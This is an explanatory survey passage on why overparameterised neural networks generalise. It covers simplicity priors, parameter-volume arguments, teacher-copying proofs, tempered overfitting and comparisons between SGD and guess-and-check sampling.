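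In a 2023 preprint, Mingard, Rees and colleagues used a tanh network with seven yes/no inputs, ten hidden layers of 40 units each and one output, which could express all 2^128 functions of those inputs. They varied σw, the spread of the normal distribution from which they drew the initial weights. When σw is large, the network enters the chaotic regime, in which similar inputs become less alike as they pass through the layers. Mingard and colleagues show that in the limit of infinite width, depth and σw, the outputs for any two different inputs are uncorrelated. Each label is then an independent coin flip, so all functions are equally probable and the network becomes the uniform learner.

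The researchers mainly compared σw = 1 with σw = 8. For each, they drew 100 million random settings of the parameters and recorded the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resulting functions. They added up the probabilities of all functions at each level of complexity to get the prior over complexity, P(K). For σw = 1, this prior was nearly flat, so the preference for simple functions roughly cancelled the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. For σw = 8, most of the probability was on complex functions.

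The network with σw = 8 was still very strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The ranking formula for ReLU networks, whose prior resembles that of the σw = 1 network, makes the most probable function about 10^36 times as probable as the average. The difference matters because there are about 10^38 functions, so these factors correspond to probabilities of about 10^-13 and 10^-2.

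The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs with a variant of SGD, stopping when the network predicted all 64 labels correctly. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each of many targets.

| | σw = 1 | σw = 8 | Uniform learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior over complexity | nearly flat | mostly complex functions | almost entirely complex functions |
| Function found most often, compared with the target | usually simpler | usually more complex | no favourite |
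| Error on simple targets | low | much higher | 50% |
| Error on very complex targets | high | high | 50% |

For simple targets, the network with the simplicity prior did far better than the one with the flat prior, although both were the same size and fitted the same data perfectly. Its advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, because a preference for simple functions was then less useful.

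#### Removing the complex functions

If the σw = 8 network fails because it can express too many complex functions, removing those functions should help. Mingard, Rees and colleagues therefore applied the same cap on complexity to the networks as to the uniform learner. The 100 training inputs leave 2^28 consistent functions, about 268 million. A computer can list them all, so the results for the uniform learner needed no sampling. For the networks, the researchers trained thousands of copies and kept only those whose functions were below the cap.

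The σw = 1 network's error hardly changed as the cap rose above the target's complexity, because its prior already made the more complex functions very improbable, whereas the uniform learner's error grows with the cap. The σw = 8 network also got worse as the cap rose, and the preprint notes that complex functions could harm it as much as they harm the uniform learner.

The two networks found almost entirely different functions. In 10,000 samples for one target, all the solutions found by the σw = 8 network had a complexity of about 70 or more, while all those found by the σw = 1 network had a complexity of about 70 or less.

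### Predicting the complexity of learned functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues also tried to predict what training would find from the prior and the data alone. The posterior probability of a single function, averaged over training sets with m examples, is approximately

P(f) (1 − ε)^m / ⟨P(S)⟩

where ε is the function's error on all inputs, (1 − ε)^m is the survival factor, and ⟨P(S)⟩ is the average probability that a random network fits the training data. The formula replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, which works well if P(S) varies little between training sets.

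No computer can evaluate this for 2^128 functions, so the researchers grouped the functions by complexity:

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × ⟨(1 − ε)^m⟩

This average covers only the five functions of complexity K that are closest to the target. The search for them covered every function that differs from the target on at most five inputs, about 276 million in all, and a sample of those that differ on more.

The first factor depends only on the network, and the second depends only on the data and the target. The second factor peaks near the target's complexity, more sharply as m grows. Suppose the closest functions at some high complexity are wrong on 20 of the 128 inputs. With 64 training examples, their survival factor is about 2 × 10^-5, so a network with a flat prior would rarely find functions of that complexity. But if the prior made that complexity a million times as probable as the target's, the network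 would find functions of that complexity about 20 times as often as functions of the target's complexity.

The researchers compared these predictions with the functions that SGD found over 1,000 random starts and training sets. The predictions captured the main trends for both networks and three targets, including how the learned functions changed as the training set grew. The predictions changed little when the researchers used the single closest function or the closest 50.

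The agreement is surprising because the approximation is crude. It treats all the probability at complexity K as if it belonged to functions as accurate as the best five. Most complex functions are wrong on about half of the inputs and have almost no chance of fitting the training data, so the formula should give complex functions too much weight. Rescaling the total to one corrects this only if the overestimate is similar at every complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues call the step an ansatz, an assumption justified by its results. The agreement supports the claim that prior and data together explain the main pattern, but the formula is not a derivation of the posterior.

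### Larger networks and real images

Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears on images by training fully connected tanh networks with up to ten hidden layers of 200 units each. They used all ten classes, with 1,000 training images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR-10, and trained until the network classified every training image correctly. Test error increased with σw and with the number of layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime.

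The researchers measured the prior over complexity for 1,000 MNIST images, using the critical sample ratio as the measure of complexity. In networks with ten layers, raising σw from 1 to 2 moved much of the prior probability to more complex functions. When the researchers corrupted 25% or 50% of the training labels to make the task more complex, the advantage of the stronger simplicity prior (σw = 1) shrank, as it had with the small network.

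These results agree with the small experiment, but they test less of the theory. The researchers could not calculate the survival factors for image tasks, so they had no predicted posterior to compare with the functions that training found. Their argument relies on the similarity between the two sets of results.

### The referees' objections

The three referees disagreed about this evidence, according to the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature Communications*. Referee 2 called a network with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units "extremely unrealistic" and considered the image results too weak to support the general claim. The referee suggested that the title mention only the small network the researchers had studied.

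The researchers compared their network to the Ising model, a highly simplified model of magnetism that keeps only the essential behaviour. They argued that the puzzle is fully present in the small network, which can express every function of its inputs and overfits when σw is large. They also pointed to calculations for infinitely wide networks, which gave very similar posteriors.

In a later round, they added an experiment with 128 yes/no inputs instead of seven. An ordinary network generalised on simple targets but not on complex ones, while networks with a slightly larger σw did not generalise at all. Referee 2 had rejected the first reply before this experiment was added, maintaining that the small network left out too much.

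The small network is relevant because it can express enough functions that a uniform learner would generalise poorly, and the researchers could make it generalise well or badly. This doesn't establish that the count and the simplicity prior also cancel almost exactly in large networks trained on images or text, where nobody has measured the prior over all functions.

Referee 3 recommended publication and liked the small, controllable problem. The referee asked for a statistical comparison of the predicted and observed posteriors, which the researchers added after a second request.

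Referee 4 wondered whether the main question was still open, since we can already use theories of kernel methods to calculate the test error of very wide networks. According to these theories, a network generalises well when it can build the target from a few of the patterns it learns most easily. The researchers replied that we can use these theories to calculate the error once we know the target, but they don't explain why networks and real targets match so often. They argued that an explanation must also cover the functions a network could have learned but didn't. Referee 4 accepted the reply and recommended publication.

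Referee 4 also asked about values of σw below 1. The prior over complexity stayed approximately flat there, and in networks with ten layers it began to change noticeably only at about σw = 1.5, so the flat prior does not depend on one carefully chosen value of σw.

The second was how ReLU networks respond to σw. Their prior hardly depends on it, so they can serve as a control. If σw affects generalisation only through the prior, ReLU networks should generalise equally well at every setting. They continued to perform well when the researchers trained them with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification and the one used in the main experiments. With mean squared error, however, a larger σw made both ReLU and tanh networks generalise worse, so the starting size of the weights can harm generalisation without much change in the prior. The researchers attribute this to the last layer,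 whose initial scale matters more when a network must match exact numerical targets. The cross-entropy results support their explanation of the main experiment, but changing σw can affect more than the prior.

### When the preference for simplicity is too strong

Mingard, Rees and colleagues could weaken the simplicity prior but could not strengthen it much. They warn that too strong a preference for simplicity would make complex functions hard to find. In the extreme case, a learner limited to functions below the target's complexity usually cannot fit even the training data.

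A strong preference for simplicity does less harm if the learner can still fit any training data. A learner that always picks the simplest consistent function has about as strong a preference as possible, but the Occam bound still guarantees a low error once the training set is large compared with the complexity of the target. The guarantee requires new inputs to come from the same source as the training examples. The preprint mentions shortcut learning, where this condition fails. For example, if every training photograph of a cow shows grass, "grass means cow" may be simpler than a rule about the animal and fits the training data equally well, but it fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

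A network can also be biased towards the wrong kind of simple function. Random networks almost never express parity, and the preprint reports that trained networks can do worse than chance on it. Inputs that differ in one digit have opposite labels under parity, so a guess based on the nearest training examples is usually wrong.

Any learner that does better than chance on some targets must do worse than chance on others, because the no-free-lunch theorems fix the average error over all targets at 50%. The increase in error on those other targets can be very small, however. Among the 2^128 functions of seven yes/no inputs, at most one in 134 million has a complexity of 100 bits or less. If a learner made no test errors on any of these targets, its average error on the rest would have to rise by less than four billionths.

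## Why functions that generalise can fill most of the parameter space

Researchers on generalisation use "entropy" for two quantities. One is the logarithm of the number of functions at each level of test error, which is largest near chance. The other is the logarithm of the parameter volume at each level of test error, which can be largest at low error. Pakman and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues wrote in 2026 of the "high-entropy advantage" of parameter settings that generalise well, where "entropy" refers to parameter volume.

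A version of the eight-input problem shows how both can hold at once. The target is "an odd number of 1s", and the model has four parameters, each 0 or 1. It always labels the five training inputs correctly, so all 16 parameter settings fit the training data. If the first parameter is 0, the model applies the target rule to every input and ignores the other three parameters. If the first parameter is 1, the other three are the labels it gives to the three unseen inputs.

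| Test errors | Consistent functions | Parameter settings | Share of the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 56% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 19% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 6% |

Six of the eight functions make one or two test errors, but more than half of the parameter settings produce the function that makes none. A learner that picks a function uniformly at random has an average test error of 50%. If it picks a parameter setting uniformly at random instead, the average is 25%.

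The volume hypothesis is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. Whether it is true depends on the target function as well as the network and the training set. If the true labels of the three unseen inputs were the opposite of what the odd rule gives, nine of the 16 settings would get all three wrong. Pakman and colleagues use this point to argue against treating volume as a basic explanation. They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions, which one can define without knowing the target. To prove the volume hypothesis, one therefore needs an assumption about the target, usually that a small network can express it.

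### How spare parameters create a preference

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger model of the same kind, whose parameters are a string of C bits. The model reads the string as a description of a function, stops at the first end marker and ignores the rest. A function whose description takes 20 bits, including the marker, therefore fills at least 2^(−20) of the parameter space, however large C is.

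The preference comes entirely from the ignored bits. If every valid string had to end at its first marker, no bits would be ignored and every description would be equally probable. A learner would then need enough data for the largest function the model can describe, even if the target were small.

The preference also disappears if the learner looks for the single most probable parameter setting that fits the data. Every string of C bits has the same probability, so this search doesn't favour strings that start with a short description. A short description has an advantage only when the learner draws strings at random, because so many strings begin with it.

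### From a lucky guess to a guarantee

Guess and check draws all of a network's parameters at random until the network fits the training data, which samples from the posterior over functions. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that this method generalises well if the labels contain no errors and a small network, the teacher, expresses the target. The student is the larger network that guess and check trains. Let p be the probability that one random draw of the student's parameters expresses the target.

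The target fits every training example, so guess and check stops when it draws the target, if not sooner. If each draw has probability p of producing the target, the procedure examines at most 1/p functions on average, no matter how many the student can express.

The guesses don't depend on the training data, so one could write down the sequence of guesses in advance and then return the first function that fits the data. The first T guesses are then a class of T functions chosen before seeing the data, as the Occam bound requires. If T is ln(1/δ)/p, the probability that the target is missing from this class is (1 − p)^T, which is at most δ. If the target is in the class, so is the function that guess and check returns, and the Occam bound limits its error.

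The bound depends on ln T, which is ln(1/p) plus the much smaller ln ln(1/δ), so a rough estimate of the waiting time is good enough. After allowing for both ways the argument can fail, Buzaglo and colleagues find that an error below ε has a probability of at least 1 − δ once

m ≥ (−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

where m is the number of training examples. The formula holds for p below 1/2 and δ below 1/5.

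Suppose p is 2^(−1000). Guess and check would need about 10^301 draws, which is infeasible, yet about 7,000 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence. The earlier bound on the posterior probability of bad functions, (1 − ε)^m / P(target), gives almost the same sample size, because p is the prior probability of the target. Buzaglo and colleagues agree that a sample size of this order is unsurprising. Their new result is a proof that p can be fairly large when the parameters are uniformly distributed.

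They also state the result in terms of volume. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, interpolators with an error of ε or more fill less than a share δ of the volume of all interpolators, where

δ = 2 exp(−(εm + ln p)/6)

In the example, δ is about 10^(−22) for 10,000 examples. For 6,900 or fewer, the formula gives no information.

### Counting the copies of the teacher

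To show that p is not too small, Buzaglo and colleagues count parameter settings that make the student behave exactly like the teacher. They assume that each weight can take one of Q equally probable values, including zero.

Suppose the possible values are −1, 0 and 1, each input consists of 100 numbers, and both networks have one hidden layer, with 5 units in the teacher and 1,000 in the student. There are no added constants, so each hidden unit has 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. Five of the student's units copy the teacher's, which fixes 505 weights. The other 995 units must not affect the output, so their outgoing weights are zero. Their 99,500 incoming weights can then have any values at all. The copy fixes only 1,500 of the student's 101,000 weights, so p is at least 3^(−1500). With d inputs, h\* units in the teacher and h in the student, the same count gives

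p ≥ Q^(−(d h\* + h))

The true value of p is larger, because the copies could be in other units and the spare units could cancel one another out instead of being disconnected.

The table shows how many examples guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence. The numbers in the last column come from applying the Occam bound to every function the student can express.

| Hidden units in the student | Weights in the student | Weights the copy fixes | Examples, random interpolator | Examples, Occam bound for the whole class |
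|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 505 | 505 | 5,700 | 5,600 |
| 1,000 | 101,000 | 1,500 | 16,600 | 1.1 million |
| 10,000 | 1,010,000 | 10,500 | 115,000 | 11 million |

Each unit added to the student has 101 weights, but the copy fixes only one of them, so each added unit raises the number of examples required by 11 instead of about 1,100.

A spare unit requires more parameters to be fixed in a deeper network, because all its weights to the copied units in the next hidden layer must be zero. Suppose two neighbouring hidden layers each have 1,000 units in the student and 50 in the teacher, and every unit has an added constant. Copying the teacher then fixes 50 × 1,001 = 50,050 of about a million parameters.

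Buzaglo and colleagues reduce this number by giving each unit a scale, an extra parameter that multiplies its weighted sum. If the unit's fixed operation turns zero into zero, as ReLU and tanh do, setting its scale and constant to zero switches the unit off whatever its weights are. The copy then fixes only 50 × 50 + 2 × 1,000 = 4,500 parameters. Many practical networks have similar scales, for instance in batch normalisation, a standard technique for keeping the values inside a network in a convenient range.

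The proof also works for convolutional networks, where channels (groups of units that apply the same weights at every position in an image) replace single units. Buzaglo and colleagues used this version to calculate how small a teacher would have to be to account for real results on ImageNet. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has a test error of about 30%. At two bits per weight, the bound would match that error for a teacher with an eighth as many channels per layer as ResNet-18, or about 241,000 parameters. For the larger ResNet-50, which has an error of about 25%, the teacher would need a twentieth as many channels, or about 159,000 parameters.

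Nobody has found such a teacher. It would have to classify every image correctly, and no known network does that even for handwritten digits. Buzaglo and colleagues add that ordinary training might not find a small teacher even if one exists. They extended the proof to teachers that make some errors, but the number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. So for real images, the theorem reduces the question about large networks to whether a suitable small teacher exists, which is still unknown.

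### The same argument for logical formulas

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, makes nearly the same argument for functions of n yes/no inputs. He considers counting the functions that fit a sample misleading, because in practice one builds a formula or a network at random, and making uniform choices during the construction doesn't make every finished function equally likely.

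Berchenko's learner builds random trees of AND and OR gates, with an input or its negation at each leaf, until one fits the sample. If the smallest tree for the target has L gates, a random tree expresses the target with probability at least (1/4)(8n)^(−L), so the learner needs at most about 4(8n)^L attempts on average. A function with accuracy at most a fits s random examples with probability at most a^s. The chance that the learner returns such a function is therefore at most roughly 4(8n)^L a^s, which is tiny if s is large compared with L ln(8n).

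For a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels, Berchenko estimates that the target could need on the order of 350,000 gates. This estimate ignores constants. When they are included, the argument guarantees an accuracy above 60% for targets of up to about 58,000 gates, and above 90% for targets of up to about 12,000. These are still large formulas, and the random trees can be much larger without affecting the guarantee.

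### Continuous weights

Copying the teacher exactly works only if each weight has a limited number of possible values. If weights can be any real numbers in a range, the settings in which 1,500 of them are exactly right have zero volume. Buzaglo and colleagues proved a version for continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, but it requires every training example to lie at least a minimum angle from the boundaries where the teacher's units switch. For generic data, this angle was so small that the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

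In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) remove the restriction to one hidden layer. They consider ReLU networks that predict numbers, with weights drawn uniformly between −M and M. A network fits an example if its prediction is within a small tolerance of the label. Its error is the probability that its prediction for a new input misses by more than that tolerance.

Each weight copied from the small network can vary within a narrow interval around its original value. Every spare unit has a large negative constant and only tiny incoming weights from the copied units, so its output is always zero and its outgoing weights can take any value between −M and M. The resulting networks occupy a positive volume of parameter space, and all make nearly the same predictions as the small network.

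With high probability, a random interpolator has an error of at most about

wdWD / m

up to constants and logarithms. Here m is the number of training examples, w and d are the width and depth of the small network (its units per layer and its number of layers), and W and D are the width and depth of the large one. The product wWD is roughly the number of weights confined to narrow intervals, because in each of D layers, w copied units send weights to all W units. The factor d reflects the precision of the copy. Each layer of the small network can magnify a slight error in the weights, so the number of digits that must be right grows in proportion to d.

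For w = 5, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 150,000. If the target needed a network as large as the student, the numerator would be W²D², or 100 million. The bound leaves out constant factors, so these figures are not numbers of examples, but their ratio shows how much a small target lowers the bound.

The proof compares the volume of interpolators whose error is t or more with the volume of all interpolators. On average, at most a fraction (1 − t)^m of the settings with error t or more fit all m examples. The interpolators together fill at least as much of the parameter space as the near-copies, whose share is about q^(−wWD), where ln q is proportional to d. Interpolators with error t or more are therefore a negligible fraction of all interpolators once tm is well above wWD ln q.

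Madhow and Wang also cover some targets that no ReLU network can match everywhere, such as a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary. A small network can replace the jump with a steep ramp, which gives wrong answers only in a thin strip. The probability that an input falls in the strip adds to the error bound.

### When some of the training labels are wrong

The proofs so far rely on a small network that both fits the training data and expresses the target, which is impossible when some training labels are wrong. Madhow and Wang solved this by adding a part to the small network that produces a narrow spike at each wrongly labelled input and does nothing elsewhere. Each layer of this part handles about c/D of the c wrong labels. The combined network is used only to prove that the interpolators have enough volume, and nobody expects a random interpolator to work this way.

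The error, measured against the true function, is then at most about

W(wD + c)d / m

An adversary may choose which labels to corrupt after seeing the inputs, as long as the changes are limited in size. If the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than m, the error still goes to zero. If wrong labels are a constant share η of the data, the bound can't fall below about Wη, which is a weak guarantee for wide networks. With W = 1,000, the bound is uninformative unless fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong. Another weakness, which Madhow and Wang point out, is that the result holds at a particular sample size and the bound eventually grows with the logarithm of m.

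Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, found a sharper answer for a narrower family, networks whose weights and unit outputs are all 0 or 1. The labels are also 0 or 1, and each is wrong with probability η. Their network combines a copy of the teacher with a part that memorises which training labels are wrong, and it reverses the teacher's answer whenever that part outputs 1.

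Memorising the wrong labels takes close to the minimum possible number of weights. Specifying which of m labels are wrong takes about mH(η) bits, where H is the binary entropy, and the memorising part of the network needs about that many weights. Since each weight has two possible values, a random network fits the noisy data with a probability of at least roughly 2^(−mH(η)). A function that disagrees with a share e of the noisy labels fits m examples with probability (1 − e)^m. This is much smaller than 2^(−mH(η)) if e is above 1 − 2^(−H(η)), so random interpolators rarely have an error rate that high.

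Harel and colleagues show that if each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the input, the error settles close to 2η(1 − η). This is the error the network would have if its predictions were also wrong with probability η, independently of the label errors. A prediction disagrees with a noisy label when exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens with probability η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η.

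| Share of wrong labels, η | Lowest possible error on noisy labels | Random interpolator, independent noise | Upper limit for any pattern of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| 20% | 20% | 32% | 39% |

Guessing gives 50% error, so the random interpolator's error is between the optimum and chance. Researchers call this tempered overfitting. Its error against the true labels is η.

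The guarantee requires at least 16 layers and a width that grows faster than m^(3/4), which Harel and colleagues concede may be impractical for real datasets. The student can have far more weights than training examples but must have far fewer units than examples, so the theorem covers overparameterised networks, but not arbitrarily wide ones.

### When the error becomes exactly zero

The bounds for correct labels approach zero as the training set grows, but never reach it. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that, under different assumptions, a random interpolator has exactly zero error after finitely many examples. The theorem assumes that the labels are exact real numbers, that some setting of the student's parameters expresses the target perfectly, and that the network's output is an analytic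 function of its parameters and inputs. A function is analytic if a power series describes it near every point, which is true of tanh networks but not of ReLU networks.

Suppose a student has three parameters and outputs abx + c, and the target is 2x + 1. The settings that express the target satisfy ab = 2 and c = 1, so they form a one-dimensional curve in the three-dimensional parameter space. An example with x = 1 and the label 3 restricts the student to settings with ab + c = 3. These form a two-dimensional surface that contains the curve, so a random interpolator has zero probability of expressing the target. A second example, with x = 2 and the label 5, adds the equation 2ab + c = 5. Only the settings on the curve satisfy both equations, so the share of interpolators that express the target rises from zero to 100%.

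In general, each example is an equation, and it removes one dimension from the set of wrong interpolators. The right settings satisfy every equation, so their dimension stays the same. Once the wrong interpolators have fewer dimensions than the right ones, their share of the volume is zero. Yoshida and colleagues show that this happens after at most

(dimension of the parameter space) − (dimension of the set of right settings) + 1

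examples. The formula gives three in the example above, one more than necessary.

For fully connected networks, they count how many parameters a copy of the teacher fixes and add one. The count is the same as for the plain discrete networks of Buzaglo and colleagues. Each layer contributes the teacher's width in that layer times the student's width in the previous layer, plus one constant per copied unit.

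The theorem depends heavily on the labels being exact real numbers. A yes/no label only determines which side of a threshold the output lies on. This rules out part of the parameter space but doesn't reduce its dimension, so the argument doesn't apply to ordinary classification. In practice, models never fit even numerical labels perfectly, so Yoshida and colleagues also consider parameter settings within a small distance r of an exact interpolator. If the output changes by at most q per unit of change in the parameters, such a setting has a squared error of at most about (qr)², with a probability close to one.

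### Wide and deep products of matrices

All the results so far give conditions under which random interpolators generalise. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that random interpolators can also completely fail to generalise. The paper studies matrix factorisation, a common simplified stand-in for a neural network. The learner must recover a matrix (a rectangular grid of numbers) from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The learner represents this matrix as a product of several weight matrices. The number of weight matrices is the depth, and the size of the inner ones is the width.

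Suppose the target is a 2 × 2 grid in which every entry is 1, and the training data contain three of the entries. A grid that fits the data can have any number as its fourth entry. But if the grid has rank one, as the target does, all its rows are multiples of a single row, so the fourth entry must be 1. Generalisation therefore depends on whether random weights tend to produce grids of low rank.

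For two weight matrices of inner width k, each entry of the product is a sum of k random terms. As k grows, the entries approach independent normal random variables. In this limit, the three known entries give no information about the fourth, so fitting them doesn't help the learner predict it. Alexander and colleagues prove this for any fixed depth and any set of measurements. As the width grows, the probability that guess and check generalises well approaches the probability that a single random draw, made without the training data, generalises well. With normally distributed weights, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

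Gradient descent does not fail in this way. Earlier work that Alexander and colleagues cite shows that with two linear layers, small initial weights and suitable measurements, gradient descent recovers the target with a probability approaching one as the width grows. They believe they are the first to prove that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent.

Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying by a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and each further multiplication compounds the imbalance. Eventually one direction dominates and the product is close to rank one. In the 2 × 2 example, the fourth entry would then be close to 1. Alexander and colleagues prove that for a rank-one target, the probability that guess and check fails to generalise falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth. They assume normally distributed weights, rescaled so that the product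 always has the same overall size, and measurements that roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices.

Their experiments used 5 × 5 targets of rank one and 15 measurements. As the width increased, guess and check got worse until it was no better than a random draw. As the depth increased to ten, it improved and its performance approached that of gradient descent. The same happened with tanh and leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, although the width theorem doesn't cover leaky ReLU and the depth theorem covers only linear networks.

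### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

The proofs based on a small teacher show that very large students can generalise well, while the width theorem for matrices predicts that they fail. The main difference is the number of examples. In the table for networks with one hidden layer, going from 1,000 to 10,000 hidden units raises the number of examples needed from 16,600 to 115,000. Alexander and colleagues increase the width without limit but keep the number of measurements fixed and smaller than the number of matrix entries. The error bounds of Buzaglo and colleagues and of Madhow and Wang then rise above 100%, so they don't rule out any outcome.

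Discrete weights don't explain the difference. The width theorem covers a broad class of symmetric distributions, including weights drawn uniformly from −1, 0 and 1 and then rescaled, so wide products of such weights fail too.

The zero-error theorem seems harder to reconcile with this failure, but it isn't evidence of a preference for small networks. For linear networks, Yoshida and colleagues prove that one example more than the number of parameters in the teacher is enough, however large the student is. A linear function of ten numbers plus a constant has only 11 unknowns, so 11 examples in general position determine it for any learner. A linear teacher with ten inputs has at least 11 parameters, so their threshold is never below the number of examples that determines the function.

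Their general formula gives the same conclusion for a 5 × 5 matrix. If the inner width of a two-matrix product is at least eight, the set of right settings has 25 fewer dimensions than the parameter space, one for each entry of the matrix. The threshold is 26 measurements, which is more than enough to determine the whole matrix directly. Alexander and colleagues used 15, so the data provide no information in ten directions.

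The results also differ in what counts as fitting the data. Yoshida and colleagues mainly study exact interpolators, whereas the width theorem covers any training loss below a threshold that stays fixed as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem doesn't rule out good generalisation if one chooses a small enough threshold for each width. They prove a version without a specified threshold, but only under much stricter assumptions.

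Adding layers worsens the teacher-based bounds but improves guess and check on matrices. These bounds are only upper limits, so the actual error can fall while they rise. In the depth theorem, the matrix to be recovered also happens to be nearly rank one, as deep products are. The same preference for nearly rank-one matrices would hurt recovery of a rank-three target.

Without rescaling, depth can even make a network's output the same for every input. Berchenko considers ReLU networks of fixed width with random weights and no bias terms. Each layer has some chance of outputting only zeros, and all later layers then output zeros too. As the depth grows without limit, the probability that the network gives the same output for every input approaches one.

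## Whether gradient descent follows parameter volume

Guess and check finds each consistent function with a probability proportional to its parameter volume. Practical training uses gradient descent, which starts from one random setting of the parameters and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network fits the training data. Gradient descent might still find functions with probability roughly proportional to their volume, or it might favour some functions more than their volume predicts, which could help or hurt generalisation.

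Gradient descent can favour a function that fills less of the parameter volume. Suppose a model has a single parameter, c, between 0 and 10. Values from 0 to 1 express a consistent function A, values from 7 to 10 express a consistent function B, and no value in between fits the training data. B fills three quarters of the fitting volume, so guess and check finds A 25% of the time. Now suppose the loss peaks at c = 6. Gradient descent moves every starting value below 6 to A and every one above 6 to B, so it finds A 60% of the time. The starting points that lead to a function are its basin of attraction, and A has the larger basin despite its smaller volume.

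So even where the volume hypothesis is true, volume may not be the reason that trained networks generalise.

### A million training runs and a million random draws

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues measured both sets of probabilities for the network that tells even digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, each time from new random weights, and stopped each run once the network classified them all correctly. They identified each trained network's function by the labels it gave to 100 test images. For comparison, they drew a million functions from the posterior of a Gaussian process, which stands in for guess and check on an infinitely wide network.

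Out of about 10^30 functions consistent with the training data, the same few tens held 90% of the probability in both the training runs and the random draws. Each function's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. SGD had an average test error of 1.88%, slightly worse than the 1.61% for random sampling from the Gaussian process. On a much smaller dataset about the ionosphere, with 301 training examples, the optimiser Adam did slightly better than random sampling, at 4.59% against 5.41%.

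The correlations were also strong for convolutional networks that classified pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network that judged film reviews. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, reduced the convolutional network's average error from 2.25% to 1.96%. It also made the most accurate function more probable, both under Adam and in the Gaussian process, which suggests that max-pooling reduces error by changing the prior.

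The agreement across 913 functions is weaker evidence than 913 separate confirmations would be. Errors on different test images are nearly independent in this experiment, so the probability of every function follows approximately from the chance of misclassifying each of the 100 test images. If SGD and the Gaussian process tend to misclassify the same few images, they will also assign similar probabilities to whole functions. The agreement is still evidence against a strong bias in SGD, since such a bias should change the chances of misclassifying individual images.

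Similar average errors are weaker evidence than finding the same functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues also tested the neural tangent kernel, a model of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the Gaussian process, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. Random sampling therefore matched SGD better than this idealised gradient descent did, which the researchers found surprising.

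The method can estimate a function's probability only if the same function appears repeatedly, so it needs easy tasks. The researchers therefore used two classes and test sets of 50 or 100 examples. With 10,000 test images, almost every run would produce a new function. The Gaussian process also requires wide networks. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that an approximation based on infinite width does not apply to practical networks.

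### The guess-and-check dispute

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) avoided the approximation by running guess and check on real networks. They also tried Pattern Search, another gradient-free method. With very few training examples, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that explaining generalisation does not require a special bias of gradient descent.

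The training sets had to be tiny. A function chosen uniformly at random fits 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 tries and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. Random networks can need fewer or more tries, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of labels.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. They collected 2,000 networks from each method. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while guess and check's stayed about the same.

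Guess and check is insensitive to the scale because their networks had ReLU units and no added constants. Doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the output and leaves every label unchanged. For SGD, however, the scale determines when training effectively stops. The loss for one example is

log(1 + e^(−z))

where z is the output for the correct class minus the output for the wrong one. If z is 0.1, the loss is 0.64 and training continues to push the outputs apart. If z is 10, the loss is about 0.00005 and there is almost nothing left to reduce. With large starting weights, the outputs are so large that the loss nearly vanishes once the labels are right, even if the boundary between the classes still passes close to the training images.

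In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but SGD improved the test accuracy of almost all of them, with results similar to SGD from an ordinary start. SGD therefore moves away from typical interpolators if it runs for long enough. Early stopping doesn't explain all of the agreement that Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found, because the optimiser Adagrad still matched their Gaussian process about as well when they continued training for 64 epochs (passes through the training data) after the first perfect fit. The two studies differ more obviously in the number of training images, since Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues used 10,000 and Peleg and Hein used 16.

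#### How to compare losses

Chiang and colleagues compared SGD with guess and check among networks with similar losses. Enlarging the weights of a ReLU network that fits the training data perfectly shrinks its loss, so they first divided each network's output by a measure of the size of the weights in each layer. Peleg and Hein also argue that this comparison is fair only between networks of the same architecture.

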